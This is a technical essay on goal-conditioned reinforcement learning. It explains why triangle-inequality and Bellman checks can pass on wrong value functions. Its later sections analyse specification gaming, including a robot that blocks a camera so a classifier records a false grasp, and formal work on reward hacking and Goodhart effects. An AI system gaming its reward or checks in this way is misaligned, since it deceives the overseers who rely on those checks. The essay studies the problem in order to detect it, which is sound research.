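The normalisation rule does not apply across policies. The correct values at A for the eight possible goals are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on down to 0.478, which add up to 5.70. Each is the highest achievable visit probability for its own goal, because an agent that reaches a square in the maze can stay there. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng et al., 2024) defines the optimal value in the same way, with a separate best policy for each goal. An agent heading for H can visit H with high probability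 even though an agent heading for B seldom does, so the values do not have to sum to 1. To use normalisation, a tester has to keep the agent's goal fixed while comparing the probabilities of visiting different states. An ordinary network V(s, g) does not allow this, because changing g also changes the policy.

In continuous spaces, the sum becomes an integral over a probability density, and a density can exceed 1. On a track half a metre long, it must reach at least 2 per metre somewhere. *C-Learning* notes that if the task ends at the goal, ordinary Q-learning with hindsight relabelling learns values between 0 and 1, so they cannot be densities. They also cannot be the true values for reaching an exact point, because with random movement the chance of hitting any exact point is zero.

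### Discounting and random outcomes

The triangle inequality still holds with discounting and random outcomes if the agent can switch policies at the waypoint. Liu and colleagues prove this for discounted costs of 1 per step when each goal is a single state-action pair. They consider an agent that follows the best policy for reaching the waypoint until it arrives, then the best policy for reaching the final goal. The best policy for the whole journey must do at least as well.

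However, a rule that adds discounted costs can miss large violations. If one leg takes 4 steps and the next takes 5, the direct distance can be at most 9 steps. With γ = 0.9, the legs have discounted costs of 3.44 and 4.10, for a total of 7.53. The rule rejects a direct estimate of 15 steps, which has a cost of 7.94, but accepts an estimate of 13 steps, which has a cost of 7.46. With two legs of 7 steps, the rule accepts any direct estimate, because each leg has a cost of 5.22 and no discounted cost can exceed 10. Converting the costs to distances, or using the product form, avoids this problem.

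The product form depends on the agent earning its reward once. If the agent instead earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal and can stay there, correct values in the maze are 9 from A to B, 9 from B to C, and 8.1 from A to C. The product of the first two is 81, so the test would falsely report a serious violation.

When outcomes are random, the value is the average of γ^T over the possible arrival times T, as in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*. The product form still holds for the best achievable averages, because the time from the waypoint onwards does not depend on how long the agent took to get there. The average number of steps also obeys the ordinary sum. However, mixing the two measures can produce a false violation. The earlier journey of either 1 or 13 steps averages 7 steps, but its value converts to 5.2 steps. Two such legs have an average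 total of 14 steps and a converted total of 10.4. Comparing a direct average of 14 with the converted total would suggest a violation, even though every number is correct.

Myers and colleagues argue in *Learning Temporal Distances* that earlier distances based on arrival times break down when outcomes are random. They propose a "successor distance":

d(s, g) = min log[p(g | g) / p(g | s)],

where the minimum is over policies. Dividing by p(g | g) removes the effect of repeated visits to the goal, so the ratio p(g | s)/p(g | g) equals the average of γ^T for that policy. The result is zero from a state to itself and obeys the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random. When results are fixed, it is simply the number of steps multiplied by −log γ.

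### Goals that cover many states

A goal such as "reach this speed" covers many states. Liu and colleagues assume a fixed mapping M(s, a) = g that assigns a goal to every state-action pair. Several pairs may share a goal, but every goal must have at least one pair. For a car, the mapping could return the speed from a state that also includes the car's position.

To extend their theorem to these goals, they replace each goal with the best single pair that satisfies it:

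Q*(x, g) = max Q*(x, x′) over all x′ with M(x′) = g,

where x and x′ are state-action pairs and Q* is the best achievable value. This requires every action to have a fixed result, and a best pair must exist. Random outcomes can break the equation. For example, if a jump lands with equal probability on either of two squares that both satisfy the goal, the goal has a value of 0.9 in the earlier convention, while each square on its own has a value of only 0.45.

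Broad goals also cannot serve as waypoints in a triangle test. In the maze, an agent in H can satisfy the goal "be in the left column" with one step through the hatch to A. An agent in D, which is also in the left column, can reach E in one step. The two legs add up to 2, but the shortest route from H to E takes 3 steps. The distances are all correct, but the first leg ends in A and the second starts in D. The waypoint therefore has to be one complete state, although the final goal can be arbitrarily broad.

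### Dense rewards

Designers sometimes add dense rewards, which give the agent feedback at every step. A dense reward can break the triangle inequality because the penalty for a step may then depend on the goal. Suppose the penalty for each step in the maze equals the number of steps remaining. The total penalty is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 from A to D and 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 from D to H. From A to H it is 28, more than the 16 for the two legs together, even though D is on the way. Valieva and Banerjee give a similar counterexample that uses straight-line distances.

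They claim that the inequality still holds under potential-based shaping if the potential φ is at least as high as the true value everywhere. Shaping adds γφ(next state) − φ(current state) to the reward, where φ is the designer's rough guess at the value of each state for the goal. This is known to leave the best policy unchanged, and it changes the value from V to V − φ. The condition ensures that the guess never makes a goal look farther away than it is. They show that the inequality can fail if φ is too low, even though the best policy stays the same.

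Based on the maze, this condition does not appear to be sufficient. One of Valieva and Banerjee's guesses converts straight-line distance into a value. In a grid where squares are one unit apart, straight-line distance is never longer than the number of steps, so the condition holds. The shaped values for γ = 0.9 are as follows.

| Journey | Steps | Straight-line distance | True value | Guess φ | Shaped value |
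|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 3 | 3.00 | −2.71 | −2.71 | 0 |
| D to H | 4 | 3.16 | −3.44 | −2.83 | −0.61 |
| A to H | 7 | 1.00 | −5.22 | −1.00 | −4.22 |

The legs now add up to 0.61, but the direct journey comes to 4.22, which breaks the inequality. The problem seems to lie in how the proof treats the first leg. In their preprint *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, Valieva and Banerjee (2024) count the shaping rewards on that leg as if the waypoint were the goal, but an agent heading for the final goal receives the rewards for that goal. Their experiments with 12 simulated robot tasks compare success rates during training and do not measure violations, so they do not show whether the inequality holds. A tester can avoid the problem by adding the known φ back to the learned values and testing the result.

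### Policies that are not optimal

These proofs of the triangle inequality all assume that the agent behaves optimally. Suppose an agent takes 3 steps from A to D and 4 steps from D to H, but stands still in A when its goal is H. Its correct arrival time from A to H is then infinite, which breaks the inequality because it exceeds 3 + 4 = 7. Wang and colleagues use a three-state example of the same kind to prove that the values of a non-optimal policy need not form a quasimetric. If the agent instead wandered and took 9 steps from A to H, it would still violate the inequality, by 2 steps.

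In such a case, the violation indicates a weakness in the policy, and the agent would do better if a planner sent it through D. The tester must therefore know which policy the values describe. Park and colleagues discuss methods that learn values from the number of steps between states in recorded trajectories. Those values describe how the agent behaved in the recordings, so they may break the inequality without containing any estimation error.

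Valieva and Banerjee consider the three-state example too extreme to be likely during training, and they give a condition under which a non-optimal policy still obeys the inequality. In effect, the policy's value must fall short of the optimal value by between c and 2c for every pair, for some fixed c. The direct journey then loses at most 2c and the two legs together lose at least 2c, so the inequality still holds, as it does for the optimal values. But c must be greater than zero, which rules out any policy that is optimal for even one pair. An agent that is one step from its goal and takes that step fails the condition, so the condition will seldom apply to a trained agent.

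### Networks that always pass

Some networks obey the triangle inequality by design. The metric residual network of Liu and colleagues first converts its inputs into lists of numbers, x and y, and then calculates

d(x, y) = ‖e(x) − e(y)‖ + max(0, h₁(x) − h₁(y), …, h_K(x) − h_K(y)),

where e and the functions h₁ to h_K are learned. The first term is an ordinary straight-line distance, which is the same in both directions. The second can differ between directions, as the maze's hatch requires. Each term obeys the triangle inequality, so their sum does too.

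Liu and colleagues also prove that, with enough functions h, this formula can approximate any continuous quasipseudometric on a compact space, such as a closed and bounded region, as closely as desired. Their proof uses the fact that d(x, y) is the largest value of d(x, z) − d(y, z) over all z. By the triangle inequality, this difference is never larger than d(x, y), and it equals d(x, y) when z = y. Each function h can then represent the distance to one choice of z.

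The triangle inequality is guaranteed for the encoded inputs. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, the goal's encoding also depends on the current state, so the same goal is encoded differently when the agent starts from w instead of s. Distances between actual states could therefore still violate the inequality.

*NFTR* (2026), a method for choosing subgoals offline, uses a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality by construction. The paper notes that the slack, d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g), is non-negative even before training, whether or not the network has recovered the true distances. A test for triangle-inequality violations would therefore find none even if the distances were arbitrary. Checks of the one-step limits and Bellman consistency can still reveal errors, because they compare the distances with the length of a step and with recorded moves.

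## What a value function that passes the checks can still get wrong

Wrong values can satisfy the constraints, just as correct values do. A whole table of false distances may be consistent if it describes a different environment. Only evidence about the real environment can then reveal the error.

### Every quasimetric fits some environment

Correct distances always form a quasimetric, and Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, that every quasimetric gives the optimal distances of some environment. They construct the environment from any quasimetric d by giving the agent one action for each state s′, which takes it straight there from its current state s in a step of length d(s, s′). Jumping directly to the goal g has length d(s, g). Stopping at a state w on the way has total length d(s, w) + d(w, g), which is never shorter, by the triangle inequality. The direct jump is therefore optimal,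 so the optimal distance from s to g is d(s, g).

The estimate of 2 steps from room P to room R passed the triangle test, even though the shortest route took 9, because a building could have a 2-step passage between those rooms. The test cannot show whether the agent is in such a building.

The proof lets moves differ in length, whereas every move in the maze has length 1. The result still holds for whole-number distances if the environment may contain extra states, because a corridor of k moves can replace a single move of length k. Without extra states, a table must meet one more condition. If it puts A two steps from H, for example, some listed square must be one step from both. A tester can check this without recorded moves but needs a complete list of states.

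### A door that does not exist

Suppose the learned distances describe the maze with an added door that lets the agent move right from A to H. The squares now form a ring that the agent can follow in either direction. The added door changes six of the 56 distances between different squares.

| Journey | Steps in the real maze | Steps with the imaginary door |
|---|---|---|
| A to H | 7 | 1 |
| A to G | 6 | 2 |
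| B to H | 6 | 2 |
| A to F | 5 | 3 |
| B to G | 5 | 3 |
| C to H | 5 | 3 |

Four of the 336 possible triangle comparisons failed when only the distance from A to H was wrong, but all 336 pass when five more distances are wrong too. The new table also puts every square at distance zero from itself and at least one step from every other square, and it gives each of the 15 real moves a length of exactly one step. A planner that uses these distances sends the agent where it would have gone anyway, so the planning-invariance test doesn't detect the errors either.

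The agent will still fail on all six journeys, because each leads it to A, where it pushes against the wall. On four other journeys, such as D to H, the false route is as long as the real one, so the outcome depends on how the agent breaks ties.

As with the single false shortcut, the Bellman check can expose the door if the tester knows where a move right from A leads. The agent's best real move from A is down to B. B is two steps from H in the table, so A should be three steps from H, not one.

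Whether the recordings include a move right from A, into the wall, depends on who made them. An agent that moved at random and visited A 50 times would almost certainly have tried it, while a skilled operator might pass through A a thousand times and never do so. Recordings of good behaviour can therefore allow more imaginary doors than recordings of aimless behaviour.

Wang and colleagues suggest that if a learned distance is small but no short path has been observed, the agent should test whether the two states are really close. An offline agent cannot run that test, but a tester can still list the suspicious pairs of states. The list will also include real shortcuts that no recorded trajectory took, and finding such shortcuts is one reason to learn values.

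A training method can instead assume that unrecorded doors do not exist. The method of Wang and colleagues makes distances as large as possible without letting the distance across any recorded move exceed that move's cost. If the recordings contain all 15 moves in the maze, this removes the imaginary door. But *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* notes that the method needs sufficient coverage of moves and start-goal pairs to recover the correct distances. If the move from D to E were missing, training would increase all 16 distances from the left column to the right column without limit. The agent would then treat reachable goals as unreachable.

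### Small Bellman errors and large value errors

Testers often measure how far values are from Bellman consistency and treat a small discrepancy as a sign of accuracy. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why this can mislead. They distinguish the value error Δ, the difference between an estimate and the true value, from the Bellman error ε, the difference between an estimate and its one-step update. For a fixed policy, the two are related by

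ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[Δ(s′, a′)],

where the average is over the next state and action. If an estimate and its successor are wrong in the same direction, most of the error cancels. With γ = 0.99, values that are all too high by 1 have a Bellman error of only 0.01. Values that are randomly too high or too low by 1 have an average Bellman error of 1, although they are no less accurate.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 over the states and actions the policy visits can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. In general, the value error can be anywhere from 1/(1 + γ) to 1/(1 − γ) times the Bellman error, so the range is widest for long-range tasks, which need a γ close to 1.

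The same cancellation happens with the imaginary door. For the goal H, the agent values moving right from A at 0.9, and the correct value is 0.430. Suppose the recordings contain that move. The agent stayed in A, which also has a learned value of 0.9, so the update gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The Bellman error is 0.09, less than a fifth of the value error of 0.470. Across all 224 combinations of a square, a move and a different square as the goal, the average Bellman error is about 0.002. A tester who looked only at the average would probably approve this value function.

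Missing data makes the problem worse, as in the earlier recordings with no step from D to E. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that if the policy can reach a state and action outside the dataset, infinitely many wrong value functions have zero Bellman error on every recorded move.

They then compared two training methods on five simulated locomotion tasks with fixed outcomes. One method directly minimised the Bellman error. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fitted the network to updates computed from an older copy of itself. The table gives results for the noisiest datasets, with Bellman errors as mean squares and value errors as fractions of the average true value.

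| Task | Bellman error, direct minimisation | Value error, direct minimisation | Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On every task, the method with the much smaller Bellman error estimated values less accurately. These networks estimated the value of one fixed policy for one reward, so the figures do not apply directly to goal-conditioned agents. The cancellation and the missing-data problem also affect those agents, because both result from comparing a value with the value at the next step.

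Bellman error can still help in choosing between trained agents. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with value error among networks trained by the same method, when the data came from the policy under evaluation. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, 2022) attributes earlier discouraging results to poor estimation and use of the errors. It proposes Supervised Bellman Validation, which estimates the expected squared Bellman error more accurately and did better than competing methods in experiments on Atari games. The chosen agent's values may still be inaccurate, however, because value errors can cancel out in the Bellman error even when it is measured exactly.

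### Consistent with which goal?

The Bellman equation has the same form for every goal. If the agent earns its reward only at the end, the goal affects the calculation only there. Changing the goal from H to G changes the values in the maze but not the equation that relates them, so values that satisfy the equation are no evidence that the agent has the right goal.

Consistency does rule out some behaviour when reward depends only on the final state. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers this case in an environment where each action has a fixed outcome. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. It chooses X over Y when it is in X, and Y over X when it is in Y, and both choices can be optimal only if X and Y are equally valuable. The same argument applies to every pair, so this policy is optimal only if all final states have the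 same value, in which case every policy is optimal.

The theorem assumes there are no earlier rewards. If we can choose any reward for each step, we can make any policy optimal and any set of values satisfy the Bellman equation. In the maze, a reward of 0.09 for each push against the wall at A would make the false value of 0.9 correct, because 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9. That reward equals the Bellman error from the recorded push. A tester who doesn't know the rewards can't tell whether the agent has misjudged the maze or is being rewarded for pushing against the wall. In goal-conditioned training, the tester does know the reward, because it depends only on whether the agent has reached its goal.

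A tester who knows the rewards but not the moves can still ask whether any set of moves would make the values consistent. For a table of distances between all pairs of states, Wang and colleagues' equivalence shows that, if step costs can be chosen freely, such a set exists if and only if the table is a quasimetric. So when the tester knows nothing about the environment, the Bellman check reduces to checking the quasimetric rules.

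These tests give a yes or a no, and one careless move can make an otherwise purposeful policy fail. A graded measure of coherence compares two ways of producing a policy:

coherence = P(policy | optimal for a random reward) / P(policy | chosen at random).

Suppose an agent can stay or cross in each of two states, X and Y, and receives a random reward for time spent in each. There are four possible policies. An optimal agent always heads for the state with the higher reward, so "go to X" and "go to Y" are each optimal half the time. Random choice would pick each a quarter of the time, so each has a coherence of 2. Always staying and always crossing are never optimal, so they have a coherence of 0.

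Larger environments have too many policies to count, but a classifier can learn to recognise which of the two procedures produced a policy. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a policy an 80 per cent chance of coming from a random reward, the estimated coherence is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The estimate may reflect quirks of the training method as well as real purpose. Drawing rewards for only a few states makes the measure favour policies that pursue few destinations.

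Even a perfect version would not detect the imaginary door. An agent that treats the door as real and is heading for H walks to A from B and C, and to H from E, F and G. If it also walks towards A from D, where the two routes seem equally long to it, its behaviour is optimal for a reward of 1 on first reaching either A or H. Its moves therefore look like competent pursuit of two destinations, although it has one goal and a false value function.

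### Comparing the agent's model with the data

It would help to know which moves the agent's behaviour assumes are possible. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a tester can use the choices of a sufficiently capable goal-conditioned agent to reconstruct a world model, meaning the probabilities of each action's outcomes.

Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Take the earlier jump, which lands on its target 10 per cent of the time. The agent can start with one action and then try to make at most k of 100 jumps succeed, or start with another and try to make more than k succeed. Its first action shows which goal it is pursuing. A good agent prefers "more than k" while k is below 10 and "at most k" from 10 onwards, so the switching point reveals the probability. The error in the recovered probability P̂ is at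 most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability, n is the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For P = 0.1, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045. For agents concerned only with the immediate result of their first action, Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover anything about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

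This theorem assumes the agent is competent in the real environment, but an agent misled by an imaginary door fails completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues also give a version that assumes only that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model. The same procedure then returns that model, which in the maze would include a move right from A that always leads to H.

Unlike checking distances, comparing the recovered model with the recordings identifies the single wrong move that caused all six wrong distances. It also makes the conflict obvious. A recorded push against the wall produced a Bellman error of only 0.09, but the model assigns that outcome a probability of zero. If the recordings do not contain the move, the comparison cannot settle whether the model is wrong, but it shows which move to test, and one push in A would be enough.

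Richens and colleagues recovered a model from agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the average error in the model fell as the agents mastered longer sequences. This is encouraging for tests of flawed agents, but the environment was tiny, and a model with a low average error could still include a door that doesn't exist. The original theorem also requires a fully observed environment and an agent that never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements and reduces the number of goals the agent has to handle.

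Most agents discussed so far accept a single state as their goal, not a choice between sequences of subgoals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers the model from the agent's action values instead. In the maze, for example, if moving right from A has a value of 0.9 for the goal H, the next state must have a value of 0.9/0.9, or 1. Only H has that value, so the move must lead to H. The paper gives conditions for recovery with fixed or random outcomes and suggests auditing as a future use. It does not cover partly observed environments.

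A simpler technique is to change one detail of a state and see how its value changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) did this with an agent trained on the game Crafter and found that the tools and materials the agent carried strongly affected the value, which the paper interprets as a sign that they measure progress. A tester could use the same technique to look for details that affect the value when they should not, but it does not produce a list of moves to compare with data.

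### A constraint used in training no longer works as an alarm

Building the triangle inequality into a network excludes many wrong value functions and keeps the correct one. But such a network always passes the triangle test, so the test can no longer reveal an error.

Suppose the training data imply a distance of 1 from A to H and correct distances for every other pair. An unconstrained network can fit these distances exactly, and four triangle comparisons will then expose the error. A constrained network can't fit them all. If it keeps the real moves at one step and minimises the total squared difference from the training distances, it gives the following values.

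| Journey | True distance | Unconstrained network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to H | 7 | 1 | 3.67 |
| A to G | 6 | 6 | 4.67 |
| B to H | 6 | 6 | 4.67 |

All the other distances remain correct. The constraint has reduced the largest error from 6 steps to 3.33, which may help the agent. But the errors still total 6 steps, spread over three distances instead of one. Every triangle comparison now passes. An agent in B that is heading for H will still go up, because A appears to be 3.67 steps from H and C appears to be 5.

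Penalising violations during training has a similar but weaker effect. The more strongly training suppresses violations, the less a tester can infer about accuracy from their absence. Fujimoto and colleagues' locomotion results show the same effect with another constraint. The networks trained to minimise Bellman error had small Bellman errors even when their value estimates were poor.

One way to avoid the conflict is to train on some constraints and test with others. In the example, the Bellman check and a recorded push against the wall would reveal the constrained network's error. A's best real move leads to B, which is 4.67 steps from H, so A should be 5.67 steps from H instead of 3.67. Another option is to train a second, unconstrained network on the same data and check it for triangle violations. These would point to conflicts in what both networks learned from the data, but the second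 network could also make its own errors, and if both networks had learned the whole imaginary door, the check would miss it.

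## Why the checks miss goals that can be gamed

The other constraints, like the Bellman equation, hold for any goal the agent is given. An agent can therefore have correct values and pass every check even if its specification accepts the wrong outcomes.

### Goals as sets of accepted states

A goal specification can be described by the set A of all states that pass it. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a common kind of test, which extracts some properties f(s) from a state and accepts the state if they are close enough to a target g:

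A = {s : D(f(s), g) < ε},

where D is a distance, such as straight-line distance, and ε is a small margin. If a robot's state has coordinates x, y and z but the goal mentions only x and z, then f drops y and the robot passes at any value of y.

The intended goal is also a set of states, I. The distance from a state to a set is the distance to its nearest member:

d(s, A) = min d(s, a) over all a in A.

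This follows Liu and colleagues, who value a broad goal by the best single outcome that satisfies it.

Suppose a robot has to grasp an object, and a classifier judges success from a camera image. From the starting pose s, grasping the object takes 12 steps, but placing the gripper between the camera and the object takes only 3. This looks like a grasp in the image, so the classifier accepts it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, mentions a robot that tricked a learned reward model in this way. The step counts are invented, and the argument below is a deduction from the definitions, not an experimental result.

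The set I contains only real grasps, while A contains real grasps and blocking poses. So d(s, I) is 12 and d(s, A) is 3. A perfect value function for the specified goal gives 3 steps, and it passes every check:

- For any waypoint w, going from s to w and then to the accepted state nearest to w is one way of reaching A. So d(s, A) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, A), and the triangle inequality holds.
- The distance is zero inside A and at least one step outside it.
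- The best first move leaves 2 steps to go, and no move brings the agent more than one step closer, so the values are Bellman consistent.

None of these arguments uses I, so they would work for any set A that the agent can reach, even one chosen at random. A check that uses only distances and moves therefore cannot distinguish a good specification from a bad one.

As with the agent that left its parcel behind, a trial run would not reveal the problem, because the robot arrives after exactly 3 steps and the classifier records a success.

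### How much the agent gains by gaming

If every intended outcome passes the test, I lies inside A. The gap

d(s, I) − d(s, A)

is then never negative, because adding members to a set cannot move its nearest member farther away. If the gap is positive, every shortest route to A ends outside I, so an optimal agent is certain to game the goal. In the gripper example the gap is 9 steps. With γ = 0.9, blocking the camera is worth 0.729 and grasping is worth 0.282, so gaming pays 2.6 times as much. If the gap is zero, an intended outcome is at least as close as any other, and the agent games the goal only if it breaks a tie that way.

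The gap depends on where the agent starts. If the gripper begins with its fingers around the object, 2 steps from a grasp and 9 from a blocking pose, the gap is zero and the robot grasps. A designer who tested only from that position would see no problem.

The formula can mislead when the specification also rejects some intended outcomes. Suppose the robot can grasp a cup by its handle in 5 steps, but the classifier rejects that grip. It accepts a grasp by the rim, which takes 12 steps, and a blocking pose, which takes 8. The gap is 5 − 8 = −3, which suggests that the agent has no reason to cheat, yet the agent will block the camera. The useful comparison is with intended outcomes that also pass the test:

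d(s, I ∩ A) − d(s, A) = 12 − 8 = 4.

Both formulas require I, and a designer who could write down I would have used it as the specification. However, people can often judge a single outcome even when they can't define success in general. If someone has confirmed that a 12-step recording ends in a real grasp, then d(s, I) is at most 12 from the recording's starting state s. A learned distance of 3 from the same state could have three explanations: the value function contains a false shortcut, the specification accepts something unintended, or the agent has found a faster way to grasp. A trial run can rule out the false shortcut. To decide between the other two, someone has to look at the object from an angle that the gripper doesn't block.

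Inspecting a sample of final states can reveal gaming that no consistency check will detect. If 5 per cent of runs end in gaming, inspecting 50 random runs gives a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

### When correct values appear to break the triangle inequality

Broad goals can also cause the opposite error, where a test rejects correct values. Suppose a robot's final goal g is to put a cup on a shelf, and a tester uses "gripper beside the shelf" as a waypoint. Two states satisfy this waypoint, state a with the gripper empty and state b with the gripper holding the cup. The robot starts in s with an empty gripper, one step from a. The cup is beyond the shelf, so the robot passes through a on its way to fetch it. Reaching g takes 10 more steps from a, but only one from b.

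The correct distance from s to g is 11, and the correct distance from s to the waypoint is 1. If the tester uses b to represent the waypoint, the second leg is also 1. The direct distance of 11 then exceeds 1 + 1, an apparent violation of 9 steps, although all three numbers are correct. The first leg ends in a and the second starts in b. With a in both places, the legs add up to 11 and the values pass. (This example, too, is worked out from the definitions.)

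The earlier maze had the same problem, but its waypoint was obviously broad. The problem is easier to miss here because a goal test that ignores the cup gives a and b identical descriptions. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that the distance between learned summaries of two different goals can be zero, and that relating this distance to how hard it is to get from one goal to the other requires further assumptions.

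A margin of error in the goal test is enough to cause false alarms. Imagine a straight track where the agent passes if it stops within one step of its target. Going from position 0 to position 20 takes 19 steps. Going from 0 to 10 takes 9 steps, as does going from 10 to 20, so the two legs add up to only 18. With ten such legs, the total is 90 steps, but the direct distance is 99. The tester can avoid this by starting each leg where the last one actually ended. The agent stops at 9, then needs 10 steps to get within one step of 20, which gives the correct total of 19.

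Such violations can be a sign of trouble for a planner, even though they do not indicate an error in the values. In *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that must move an object to one place and then to another. The fastest way to the first place may be to throw the object, but it can then land where the robot cannot pick it up again. They prove that an agent that pursues each goal optimally in turn can fail to complete a sequence that another agent could finish. In their proof, the agent has two actions. The first reaches the first goal immediately but makes the second goal unreachable, while the other may need several attempts but keeps the second goal within reach. If each attempt failed half the time, the second action would take 2 steps on average, so the agent would choose the first action.

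The problem disappears when each goal specifies a complete state, because the agent then can't choose which state to end up in. But complete states are overly strict goals, which Vélez García and colleagues found very harmful to training. Rupf and colleagues keep the broad goals and plan for the whole sequence of goals at once.

### Can an imperfect specification be safe?

A designer who cannot describe I exactly might accept a flawed specification if raising its score never made the real result worse. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the specification, and J₂(π) its expected total reward under the intended goal. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

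J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. Rewarding the robot only for the attic is hackable, because it would rather clean the attic than both of the other rooms, while the owner would prefer the two. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more to the owner than either rewarded room. A reward that treats all rooms alike can also be hackable or unhackable, depending on how much each room matters to the owner. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the reward is unhackable, because cleaning any two rooms is better than cleaning any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the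 other two, but the robot would prefer the two.

Unhackable rewards are rare once policies can act at random. In the gripper example without discounting, grasping scores 1 on both the specification and the intended goal, doing nothing scores 0 on both, and blocking scores 1 on the specification and 0 on the intended goal. The rewards are unhackable over these three policies because the two scores do not rank any pair in opposite orders. Adding a policy that tosses a coin to choose between grasping and doing nothing makes the rewards hackable. This policy scores 0.5 on both, so blocking beats it on the specification but loses to it on the intended goal.

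Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable (raising one never lowers the other) only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same score. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so mixing two policies can produce any score between theirs. The result still holds if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

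Unhackability is less restrictive when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that if such a set contains at least two policies that behave differently, every reward has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently but still distinguishes some of them. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. But such a partner may be useless to a designer who doesn't know the intended reward. With discounting, the gripper example is hackable even without the coin toss, because blocking scores 0.729 and grasping scores 0.282.

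Under this strict definition, two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find either policy. Hackability does not guarantee that an agent will exploit the specification, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, but it means the designer cannot rule this out without limiting the policies or the amount of optimisation.

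### When optimisation starts to hurt

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why training on a flawed reward can help at first and do harm later. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the specified reward fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises the intended reward as long as the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face, it must turn to follow it, and the intended reward may then start to fall.

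A simplified version of the gripper example has two dimensions, the share of runs in which the robot grasps and the share in which it blocks. It does nothing in the remaining runs. The specified score is 0.282 × grasping + 0.729 × blocking, while the intended score is 0.282 × grasping. Suppose the robot starts by grasping in 10 per cent of runs and blocking in another 10 per cent.

| Stage of training | Grasping | Blocking | Doing nothing | Specified score | Intended score |
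|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| No idle runs left | 32% | 68% | 0% | 0.585 | 0.091 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.729 | 0 |

At first, runs where the robot grasps and runs where it blocks both replace idle runs, so the intended score more than triples. Once no idle runs are left, the robot can block more often only by grasping less often.

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop training. The designer supplies θ, the largest angle that might separate the specified reward from the intended one. Training stops at the first policy π for which the next step, to π′, satisfies

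(J₁(π′) − J₁(π)) / ‖η′ − η‖ < sin(θ) × ‖R‖,

where η and η′ are the two policies' lists of frequencies. The left-hand side is the gain in specified reward per unit of movement, and ‖R‖ is the largest such gain possible in any direction.

In the gripper example, the largest possible gain is 0.782 and the true angle is 69 degrees, so the threshold is 0.729. The first stretch of training gains 0.782 per unit and the second gains 0.316, so the rule stops training at the turn, when the intended score peaks at 0.091. This avoids the decline but doesn't produce a good policy, since a robot that always grasped would score 0.282. The rule also depends on choosing θ well. A designer who trusted the classifier and set θ to 20 degrees would get a threshold of 0.267, and training would continue until the robot did nothing but block the camera.

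Karwowski and colleagues looked for declines of this kind in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and environments with random transitions. The intended reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. They generated both rewards at random and blended them to vary the angle between them, so this figure is not an estimate of how often specifications written by people would fail. Their stopping rule prevented every decline, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

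### Small errors and complete breakdowns

In a comment on the forum post that introduced *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation". If a measure is always within ε of the true score, choosing the option with the highest measured score loses at most 2ε, because the measure can undervalue the best option by at most ε and overvalue the chosen one by at most ε. Wentworth argued that real failures happen because the measure stops tracking the goal altogether under some conditions. His examples include a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. A method that assumes a limit on the angle between the rewards assumes that no such breakdown will occur.

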